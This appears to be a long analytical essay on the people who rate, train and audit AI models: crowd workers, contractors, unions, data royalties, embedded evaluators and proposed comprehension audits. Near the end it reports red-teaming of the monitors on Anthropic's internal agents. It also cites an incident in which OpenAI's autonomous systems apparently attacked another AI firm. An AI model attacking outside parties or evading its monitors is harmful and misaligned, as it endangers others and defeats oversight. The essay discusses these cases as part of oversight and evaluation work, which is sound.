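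Requiring agreement across viewpoints makes it harder for one faction to get a note approved, but it doesn't help with mistakes that both sides share, including any they pick up from the same chatbot.

### Voting on the models themselves

LMArena lets the public compare AI models. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, and has since become a company. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, after which the site reveals the models' names. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. Developers also use this formula to train reward models.

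Voters can use the models for free but are not paid, although their votes are valuable. The company sells evaluations to AI developers, and investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026. A high rank is also useful publicity, which gives developers a reason to aim for the ranking itself.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will usually appear better than it is. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The paper also found that a few large developers received much more of the voting data than others and could use it to train models to do well on the site. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis.

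People can decide every comparison and still have little control over the ranking. Even if all the votes were honest, voters decided only which of two answers they preferred, while the company and the developers decided which models to enter and which scores to publish.

Yupp, a rival start-up, launched in June 2025 with $33 million from investors. It gave people credits for comparing answers, and they could spend the credits on the site or exchange them for cash. It shut down in spring 2026. This is weak evidence against paid voting, because start-ups fail for many reasons. But Yupp was competing with a site that collected the same kind of judgement for free, and paying for votes gives people a reason to click without reading. Unpaid voting removes that incentive, although anyone who wants a particular model to win can still cheat.

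## Surveys and interviews with contributors and those who hire them

Paid contributors can finish faster by letting a chatbot do the work, and many of the researchers who hire them have seen signs of it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowds for written answers, 44 had seen answers they thought a language model had written.

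The 44% is a share of researchers and does not show how many contributors use AI. A researcher who caught one person in 500 counts the same as one who caught 200. The figure also excludes AI use that researchers failed to notice. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had seen AI-written answers, a higher rate than among those with one or two years. Newer researchers may be missing it, or may have run fewer studies. However, as Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge, researchers who consider AI use a problem were probably more likely to take part.

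Contributors themselves gave a more direct figure. In a 2025 study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, which the survey cites, 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. Some users probably didn't admit it, and some of those who did may have used a model only once. A 2023 estimate was that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on models to produce text, but chatbots have changed so much since then that the estimate is mainly of historical interest.

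These figures are for written answers. Choosing between two answers takes much less effort than writing one, so contributors have less reason to copy. But copying is also much harder to detect. Several of the experiments on human raters used people recruited through Prolific. If some of the "unassisted" raters asked a chatbot, their mistakes would have been more like a model's, and the experiments would probably understate how much independent people can add.

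### How employers detect AI use

The 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers relied mostly on style and speed.

| Sign of AI use | Researchers who reported it, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Writing that sounds like AI | 28 |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 |
| Very fluent or generic answers | 19 |
| Very similar answers from several people | 14 |
| Leftover formatting symbols | 14 |
| Close resemblance to known model output | 13 |
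| The contributor said so | 9 |
| An automated detection tool | 5 |

A preference label has no writing style, so most of these signs are useless for it. They are unreliable even for text. Suppose that 340 of 1,000 contributors use AI, and that a reviewer spots 60% of them but also wrongly suspects 10% of the others. The reviewer would flag 204 people who had used AI and miss the other 136. The reviewer would also flag 66 people who hadn't used it, so about a quarter of the accusations would be false. These error rates are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because researchers rarely find out who used AI.

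Forty-one of the 44 had expected AI use before collecting their data, and 31 of those took precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. Ten disabled copying and pasting. Of the ten who expected AI use but took no precautions, half did not know what to do. Prolific now offers checks meant to detect AI-written answers, but earlier research has found that such obstacles reduce AI use without ending it. Autonomous agents can also complete whole surveys with no person involved.

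Researchers then responded in widely different ways. Twenty-five excluded the suspect answers, but six kept them and treated them like any others. Seventeen rejected contributors' submissions, and seventeen blocked the contributors. Thirteen took no action against anyone. A contributor could therefore lose a day's pay with one employer for work that another would have accepted.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI use is wrong. Of 120 who gave an opinion, 61 described situations where some help would be acceptable, most commonly correcting grammar, and 14 said it never would be. Ten accepted having people check a model's draft. This would turn writers into reviewers, who might move towards the model's suggestions as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators did. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which they had not been asked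 to avoid.

### Contractors removed from OpenAI projects

Commercial data companies forbid AI use more strictly because they sell verified human judgement. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology news site 404 Media that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for breaking this rule. One internal document described projects with more than 10,000 contractors. A contractor said people used AI "all the time" and managers had caught "tons" of them.

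Some contractors review other contractors' work, partly to look for AI use. Under the instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers must not use detection tools such as GPTZero, because the tools are unreliable. They must not use AI for their own work either, including the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation. They have to judge by the overall pattern of clues such as repeated words, punctuation and speed.

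The document also instructs reviewers not to explain their suspicions, since people who know the clues can hide them. This is sensible for catching cheats, but an honest contributor who writes like a chatbot would find it hard to defend themselves. One contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter, in which the employer said it had found issues with the "authenticity" of the work.

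Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. The documents are good evidence of the rules and the size of the projects. The number of people removed is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from a few anonymous contractors. Nobody outside the companies knows how much AI-written material has passed review.

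Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A check for AI use would never detect this. The contractor doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too, and for common judgements they were probably right. In the earlier example of the nervous speaker, if 2% of contributors always reversed their honest choice, the warmer answer's share of the labels would fall only from 73% to about 72%. Sabotage would do much more damage to a project that depends on three or four specialists.

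The contractor who admitted using AI said they needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work or sense of contributing to society. Paying more for accurate answers might not have helped, because someone who copies a good model's answers also earns most of the bonus. A few respondents in the survey of researchers thought contributors would use AI less if tasks were meaningful, fairly paid and possible to finish in the time allowed.

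### Pay, waiting and time limits

Many contributors say they cannot do their tasks in the time allowed. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. It comes from the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and the report also criticises unclear standards for evaluating their work.

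Respondents worked a median of 29 paid hours a week for a median of $15 an hour, far below the rates recruiters advertise to specialists. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for this time. A worker with the median pay and hours who also waited eight hours unpaid would earn $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly for food or medical care, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

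A union that campaigns for better conditions ran this survey, and people with complaints were probably more likely to answer it, so the percentages should not be applied to all American data workers. Respondents also gave their opinion of their training, which does not measure how often they made mistakes. However, experts in much better-paid work have described similar pressure.

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge, including Katya, the Mercor contractor whose first project ended within days. Nearly all of them said that as projects went on, the demands grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Most used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. They are not a representative sample, and a journalist looking into bad conditions is more likely to hear from people who have experienced them. Mercor replied that its contracts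 are for projects that can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

One of Dzieza's interviewees, a retail expert, had to write requests that a model would fail to answer well. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the software that tracked her work, asked two chatbots how to make her request harder, and asked another to make the result sound more human. With less than half the original time, she supplied less of the expertise that the developer was paying for.

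Chris, a television writer, turned off the same software so that he could read instructions and finish tasks unpaid. He had seen colleagues mention in the chat channel that they had exceeded the target, and the next day they were gone. If many people turn off the software while they work, the company's records will show them meeting a target that they missed, and managers could take this as a reason to lower it again. A developer that relied on those records would also misjudge how much thought went into each answer.

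Some contributors spend much of their time looking for the next project. A screenwriter whose essay Longreads featured was hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible. Such turnover affects the quality of contributors' judgement as well as their income, because a person who changes project every two weeks has little time to learn a standard or notice that a model keeps making the same mistake.

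### Work in lower-wage countries

SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, studied the terms and conditions of 30 companies that arrange data work. Twenty have their headquarters in the United States, but much of the labour takes place in poorer countries, where pay is lower and legal protection weaker. Terms and conditions are useful evidence of what a company allows itself to do, but finding out how it treats people takes interviews and surveys at each company.

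Kenya is one of the best-known cases. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) cites a Time magazine investigation that found that Kenyan employees of Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company that describes itself as an "ethical AI company", had earned less than two dollars an hour. The paper places the case within a wider system in which outsourcing companies stand between workers and the technology companies that use their labels, and workers often have precarious contracts.

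AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. The comparison is more convincing for insecurity and chains of contractors than for pay, since their respondents' median wage was more than seven times what the Kenyan workers earned, though living costs also differ.

An interviewer at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, has so far spoken to ten data workers in China and Australia. According to these interviews, insecure job markets and low social status pushed young people with good digital skills into labelling. Ten people are too few to compare the two countries, but their accounts resemble those of the American graduates and laid-off professionals who took the work because they could not find the job they wanted.

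In another project, the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers research their own working conditions. Tech Policy Press traces the method to 1880, when Karl Marx wrote 100 questions for workers about their jobs. One speaker had nightmares about doing the work and wondered how it had affected the people who actually did it. Workers may tell a colleague things they would hide from an employer or a visiting academic. But a researcher who shares their grievances may ask less about the parts of the job that go well.

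### What people like about the work

Contributors have several reasons to stay. Respondents to the union's survey valued flexible and accessible work, though they complained about pay. In a survey of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, about 60% used it to supplement other work, according to UCLA Anderson Review. One in five called the platform unfair, and people who found their tasks boring were six times as likely to do so. Boredom may make people resentful, or people who already feel badly treated may lose interest. The survey covered only people still using the platform, so it may have missed the most dissatisfied.

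The work can be lucrative and varied for people with the right mix of skills and enough luck. Katya enjoyed experimenting with the models on her first project, was paid well, and told Dzieza that it was "like having a real job". He also met a playwright who was earning $10,000 a month and a chemist who had found work demonstrating poker and singing for AI.

Of the four journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Khaleda Khan in Canada and Darius Osborne in the United States earned more from AI training than from journalism, while Bisma Farooq in India and Bettina Blass in Germany usually earned less. Khan found that her reporting skills transferred well to her job at xAI, where many of her colleagues had backgrounds in the humanities. Osborne, who checks AI-generated videos for Meta, felt he wasn't using his journalism skills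 at all, but the pay let him keep freelancing. Farooq found the competition for tasks exhausting and stopped doing the work.

All four appeared under their own names, so their accounts are easier to check, but they may have been more careful about criticising a past or future employer. None rejected AI outright, perhaps because people who do are unlikely to take such a job. Khan and Osborne both wondered whether they were training their replacements. In the union's survey, 36% thought they were training AI to do their own jobs and 52% thought it would replace other people's. Such beliefs are poor evidence of what a model will be able to do, but they may affect how much effort people put into teaching it.

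### Who the work is for

Contributors can judge an answer better if they know what it is for. Someone rating medical advice might accept a simplification for a school quiz that would be dangerous in a hospital. But according to Dzieza, Katya was typical in not knowing who her customer was, and data companies usually also give each project a code name. Workers who discover the customer's identity are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement let people describe their work only in very general terms, as improving models for a leading AI company. In public forums, contributors are so afraid of breaking these rules that they replace the code names with their own, such as "Poe" for a project called "Raven".

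Secrecy is incomplete. Thousands of people on one Mercor project knew they were labelling Instagram videos for Meta, and some contractors know which product they are working on. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, some containing sensitive personal information. They rate and criticise the answers, and check whether ChatGPT flatters users too much or presents itself as too human. They are well placed to notice a new kind of harm because, unlike most outsiders, they can see how the model behaves with people who don't know that anyone is watching, but their access reduces users' privacy.

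Confidentiality also weakens contributors' position in the market. Contributors who are not allowed to describe past projects have trouble building the kind of reputation that Miller and Drexler's market relied on, and may have to start again on each new platform. Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that developers benefit because workers who cannot prove what they have done cannot demand what they are worth. Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, because a project can reveal a model's weaknesses to competitors.

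The two journalists who could best explain the purpose of their work were hired directly by the company building the system. Blass spent a year and a half writing rules, such as putting the most important facts first, for a German start-up's tool that turns press releases and police alerts into news articles. Khan traced how xAI's chatbot Grok had reached its answers and corrected it when it invented facts about politics or crime. Both could connect their judgement to something the product did. Two cases are too few to establish that being hired directly causes this. Being hired directly also did not give Khan lasting work, since xAI did not renew her contract after six months.

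### Objecting to an instruction

On the Mercor projects that Dzieza describes, a contributor who thought an instruction was wrong would usually have to raise it with a young manager in a chat channel. Several professionals complained of contradictory instructions. When Chris asked for guidance, he might be sent a picture of a dog rolling its eyes and told to use his judgement, although he believed he could lose the job if he judged wrongly.

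Contributors could lose even these channels. In November 2025 Mercor ended the Instagram project and invited its roughly 5,000 workers to a new one, which turned out to be the same job for 24% less pay. The company had deleted the help and support rooms from the new project's chat system and turned off private messages. When workers asked in the remaining rooms whether they had to repeat their assessments, there were no team leaders to answer them. On Surge AI's platform, contributors may not learn that they have been dismissed until they log in and see no tasks. One man who taught voice models to respond with suitable emotion found that the support button no longer worked.

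Refusing a task can also put a contributor's future work at risk. According to a lawsuit filed against Mercor in December 2025, one worker accepted a project and then learned that it involved recording himself reading sexually explicit scripts. The suit alleges that he risked losing access to the platform if he withdrew. This is one side's account, but workers plausibly face the same pressure wherever a company can remove them without giving a reason.

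These accounts mostly cover pay, instructions and dismissal, with much less evidence about what happens when a contributor finds a hazard. A rater can give a dangerous answer a low score, and the next model may learn to avoid it. But a rater can't easily use a low score to report that the rating instructions themselves reward dangerous answers, or that a model appears to be deceiving its raters. Contributors who take such a concern outside the company may break a confidentiality agreement. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want companies to let workers organise and bargain without fear of breaking such an agreement.

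In the union's survey, 74% of respondents were concerned that AI would spread disinformation and 54% were concerned about surveillance. Much of the public shares these worries, so these figures do not show that contributors have seen anything unusual in their work. It would be more useful to ask contributors whether they had ever reported a specific danger, who received the report and whether anyone replied.

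### Finding out what a judgement changed

Contributors rarely learn what happened to their work. People across the industry told Dzieza that a developer usually orders data after finding a weakness in its model, for example in chemistry. Chemists produce a batch, and the project pauses while the developer tests the effect. The developer may then order more, ask for something slightly different or stop. The chemists' judgement can affect that decision, but they usually see only that the project has paused. A senior employee of a data company told him that developers don't keep the data companies informed either, sometimes because they don't yet know what they need.

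Without this feedback, contributors have trouble improving. A chemist who never learns that the judge model misapplied half her criteria will probably write similar ones for the next batch. She also cannot tell whether a developer ignored her warning or acted on it. Neither the contractor who picked the worst answers nor the careful people on the same projects could check whether their choices made a difference.

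Contributors who write difficult questions get one kind of feedback, because they can see when a model stops failing. A man with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he had steady work for about a year writing rubrics. To submit one, he had to find a request that the model got wrong, which became much harder late in 2025. Whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, the model found the right papers, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at most. Everyone else had the same trouble, and the project soon ended. When he looked for another, he found requests only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. He had been out of work for five months when he spoke to Dzieza.

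## Cases where contributors have royalties, bargaining power or authority

The linguist whose project ended had no claim on the rubrics he had sold and no say in how the developer used them. A few arrangements give contributors more than payment per task. Data workers at an Indian nonprofit are entitled to more money if their work is resold, some raters have formed unions, and small teams of outside researchers have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI with a right to publish what they find.

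### Royalties for data workers in India

Karya, a nonprofit launched in Bengaluru in 2021, pays low-income people in India to record speech and do other data work. It sells the data to large technology companies at the market rate, covers its costs and passes the rest on to poor rural communities, according to Time magazine. Local charities help it offer jobs to the poorest people first. It pays at least $5 an hour, far more than most data workers in India earn.

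Karya's workers also have a right to income from later sales. Under its licence, described in Storyboard18's *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage*, if Karya builds a dataset of spoken Marathi for Microsoft and then sells it to Google, the people who made the recordings get paid again. Most Indian data workers have no such right. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* says their contracts pay for the hours spent recording and rarely include a claim on future use.

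Karya's scheme puts part of the data-as-labour argument into practice, but workers earn royalties only when the dataset is sold again, so Microsoft could train ten models on the Marathi recordings without owing anyone more money. Workers also depend on Karya to find a second buyer, track who recorded what and keep offering the licence.

By July 2026, Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages directly to workers in India and signed up more than 200,000 people. That averages about $22 each, or less than four and a half hours at the minimum rate. Active workers probably earned more, since many of those who signed up may have only just joined. The Indian workforce grew from just over 50,000 to 130,000 during 2025, according to Karya's annual report. Co-founder Vivek Seshadri agreed in an interview with Marketplace that this is gig work. The $4.42 million is a total for wages, so it is good evidence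 that Karya pays people but not of what the resale right has been worth to them.

Karya's royalties also give its workers no say in what a buyer does with their voices. A data cooperative can give contributors control over how their data is used. MIDATA, founded in Switzerland in 2015, lets people keep health data in a personal account and choose which research projects may use it. Account holders can join the cooperative and vote on how to run it, but it was not set up to pay them for their data. MIDATA's founders designed it for medical research, so it is only indirect evidence about AI training. If a cooperative turned a developer away, the developer could often buy similar data elsewhere.

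### Unions, lawsuits and labour law

A union could bargain over the use of data as well as pay, but many contributors have trouble forming one. In the United States, federal law protects employees who organise, but not independent contractors. Contractors who agree to refuse work below a certain price may break competition law. The GlobalLogic raters could take their complaints to the federal labour board because they were employees. A Mercor contributor with the same complaint would first have to show that the company had misclassified them as a contractor.

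Workers sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that the companies had treated them as independent contractors when they were employees. The companies have reason to fight the lawsuits, because employees can claim a minimum wage, overtime and pay for required training. A victory would make it easier for workers to organise, but it would not entitle them to know how a developer used their labels.

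In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked for outsourcing companies on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Such a union has to deal with both the outsourcing company and its client, which can move the work to another supplier or country. AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe the resulting competition as a race to the bottom. In their survey, 86% of American data workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and people in that position can rarely afford a long strike.

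The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to turn into national law by 2 December 2026, may help contributors. It covers companies that organise paid work through a website or app, including work done entirely online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A data company that hands out rating tasks and tracks people's time with software appears to fit this description, even though most of the debate over the directive concerned drivers and couriers.

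Where a platform directs and controls the work, the directive presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A person must make any decision to close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. It must also give workers a way to contact each other privately. These rules address several of the complaints Dzieza heard, such as dismissals that people discovered when their tasks disappeared, and the removal of private messages on the Instagram project. But the rules protect people who work in the EU, so they do little for contributors in Kenya, India or the United States.

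In 2025 the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, chose to draft a global convention on platform work and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The convention would bind only the countries that ratify it. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after a second country ratifies them, so no contributor could rely on this one by December 2026.

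Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess people for loans, so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. The requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest for most such systems. It covers the oversight of systems in use, so it would help a bank employee reviewing loan decisions but give no rights to the contributors who trained the model.

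### Evaluators inside the developers

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun this arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

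These researchers are contributors too, but they see far more than a rater does. Six people from METR have company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools on nearly the same terms as the company's own risk assessors. OpenAI offers narrower access on varying terms.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
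|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems | Its risk assessments; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts, for six weeks | A report on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
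| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | General findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has a separate agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and it can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

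Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can also take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted report. At least one of the models Transluce can study is for internal use only, and the public will not see the results for such models.

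NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo can publish a problem revealed by an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

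Some of the evaluators with the strongest rights do this work without pay from the developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR had funding commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is not accepting payment either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. This is a problem for the idea of basing oversight on paid judgement, because an evaluator who needs a developer's money has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A data company like Mercor cannot do business without that money.

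### What METR's access produced

Apollo and Transluce have barely begun their work, so METR provides most of the evidence on results. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and that the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Both versions can be true, but the public one would have left readers too confident that the figure was below 2.

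The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such measures to decide when it needs stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On the three tests for a meaningful role, this judgement was clearly informative, because METR used evidence outsiders lacked and reached a different conclusion from the company's.

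Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe the important evidence it had to leave out. That is much better than a veto, since the public knows that evidence is missing. But a second expert can't check METR's reasoning without the same access.

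It is harder to tell whether METR changed what Anthropic did. NPR reports that METR's findings alarmed people in the field and that some called for new regulation, so the findings had an effect outside the company. Neither developer has announced that an evaluator can block a release. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside, but bank supervisors have legal powers and do not need the bank's permission to stay.

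### Testing whether people still understand the work

AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who barely looks at raw code any more. If the people who approve a change don't understand it, they are rubber-stamping it. An evaluator might read every internal message and still find that nobody at the company can explain what it has built. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand it.

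An auditor would choose a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change in how a model trains, and study its code, results and records of decisions. The people responsible would hear about the audit only when the meeting was being scheduled, so they would have little time to cram. In a session of about ninety minutes, they would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. Each important part would need at least one team member who understood it, but nobody would have to know everything.

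To pass the audit, a team would need to know the design, code and process thoroughly and the results well. The team would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since the whole industry struggles with that, so it could pass while knowing very little about what goes on inside its model. A team that understood its experiment but drew a poor scientific conclusion could also pass.

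After a failure, the developer would have to pause any release that depended on the work, including internal releases, until the auditors confirmed that the team had filled the gap. The pause would continue during any appeal. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw releases already affected. For smaller gaps, the auditors could give a conditional pass with a deadline. Individual researchers would not face discipline, which should make them less inclined to bluff.

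Auditors would check only a sample of the work. If a share *f* of all projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. These figures assume that auditors always recognise a failure. If they missed half of them, 17 audits would have about a 90% chance at the 25% rate.

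A small number of random audits would miss most failures. Suppose a company completes 200 projects in a quarter and nobody properly understands 50 of them. Seventeen random audits would uncover about four of those, and the other 46 could go ahead unless the auditors then looked more closely. Much of the benefit of auditing would have to come from people taking more care because they might have to explain themselves. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. The recent experiments with human raters did not test this effect, so the 1996 result is relevant, but it is 30 years old and did not involve AI researchers.

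To find out whether human review is already weakening, Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with visible signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the typical regular programmer's code output rose by 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. The figures are therefore compatible with reviewers working as hard as before but being unable to keep up. Open-source projects also differ from the private work of leading developers, so the study is only indirect evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI.

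No developer has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over about three months, which would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. The pilot would have no power to stop a release. They acknowledge that if it found no gaps, either staff understood their work or the audits were poor at detecting ignorance. A developer could help tell which by having a few people sit an audit on a project they had not worked on. If they passed, the audit would be too easy.

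The proposal also depends on the developer's cooperation. A company racing its competitors could weaken the standard or stop inviting auditors, and auditors who wanted to keep their access might grade generously. Bodkin and colleagues therefore favour an eventual legal requirement, with accredited auditors whom the company does not choose.

### A few specialists or many contributors

Almost none of this authority reaches ordinary contributors. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI, while about 30,000 people work for Mercor in a given week. A comprehension auditor would need a subject expert's technical knowledge and about two weeks of training before starting. None of these roles would change the position of a contributor who grades ChatGPT conversations.

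A small group is also likely to share assumptions. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

A few well-informed people can find problems that thousands of raters would miss. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Later that year, a two-person team from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, according to METR's list of its work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's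 autonomous systems attacked another AI firm, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Hiring more people to compare finished answers would not have prevented it either.

This reply is convincing for faults that leave traces in code, training records or monitoring systems, but less so for mistakes that only someone with knowledge outside AI research would recognise. A dozen AI researchers are unlikely to notice that a model recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, or misrepresents a custom that only local sources describe. Pharmacists and native speakers might notice immediately, but they lack access to the training records that could explain the error.

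Contributors and embedded evaluators could make up for each other's weaknesses if they could talk. Developers could let the evaluators interview contributors as well as employees, and exempt those conversations from confidentiality agreements. A pharmacist who suspected that a rubric rewarded dangerous advice could then report it to someone able to check how the developer had used the rubric and publish the result. The developer would still decide whether to release the model.
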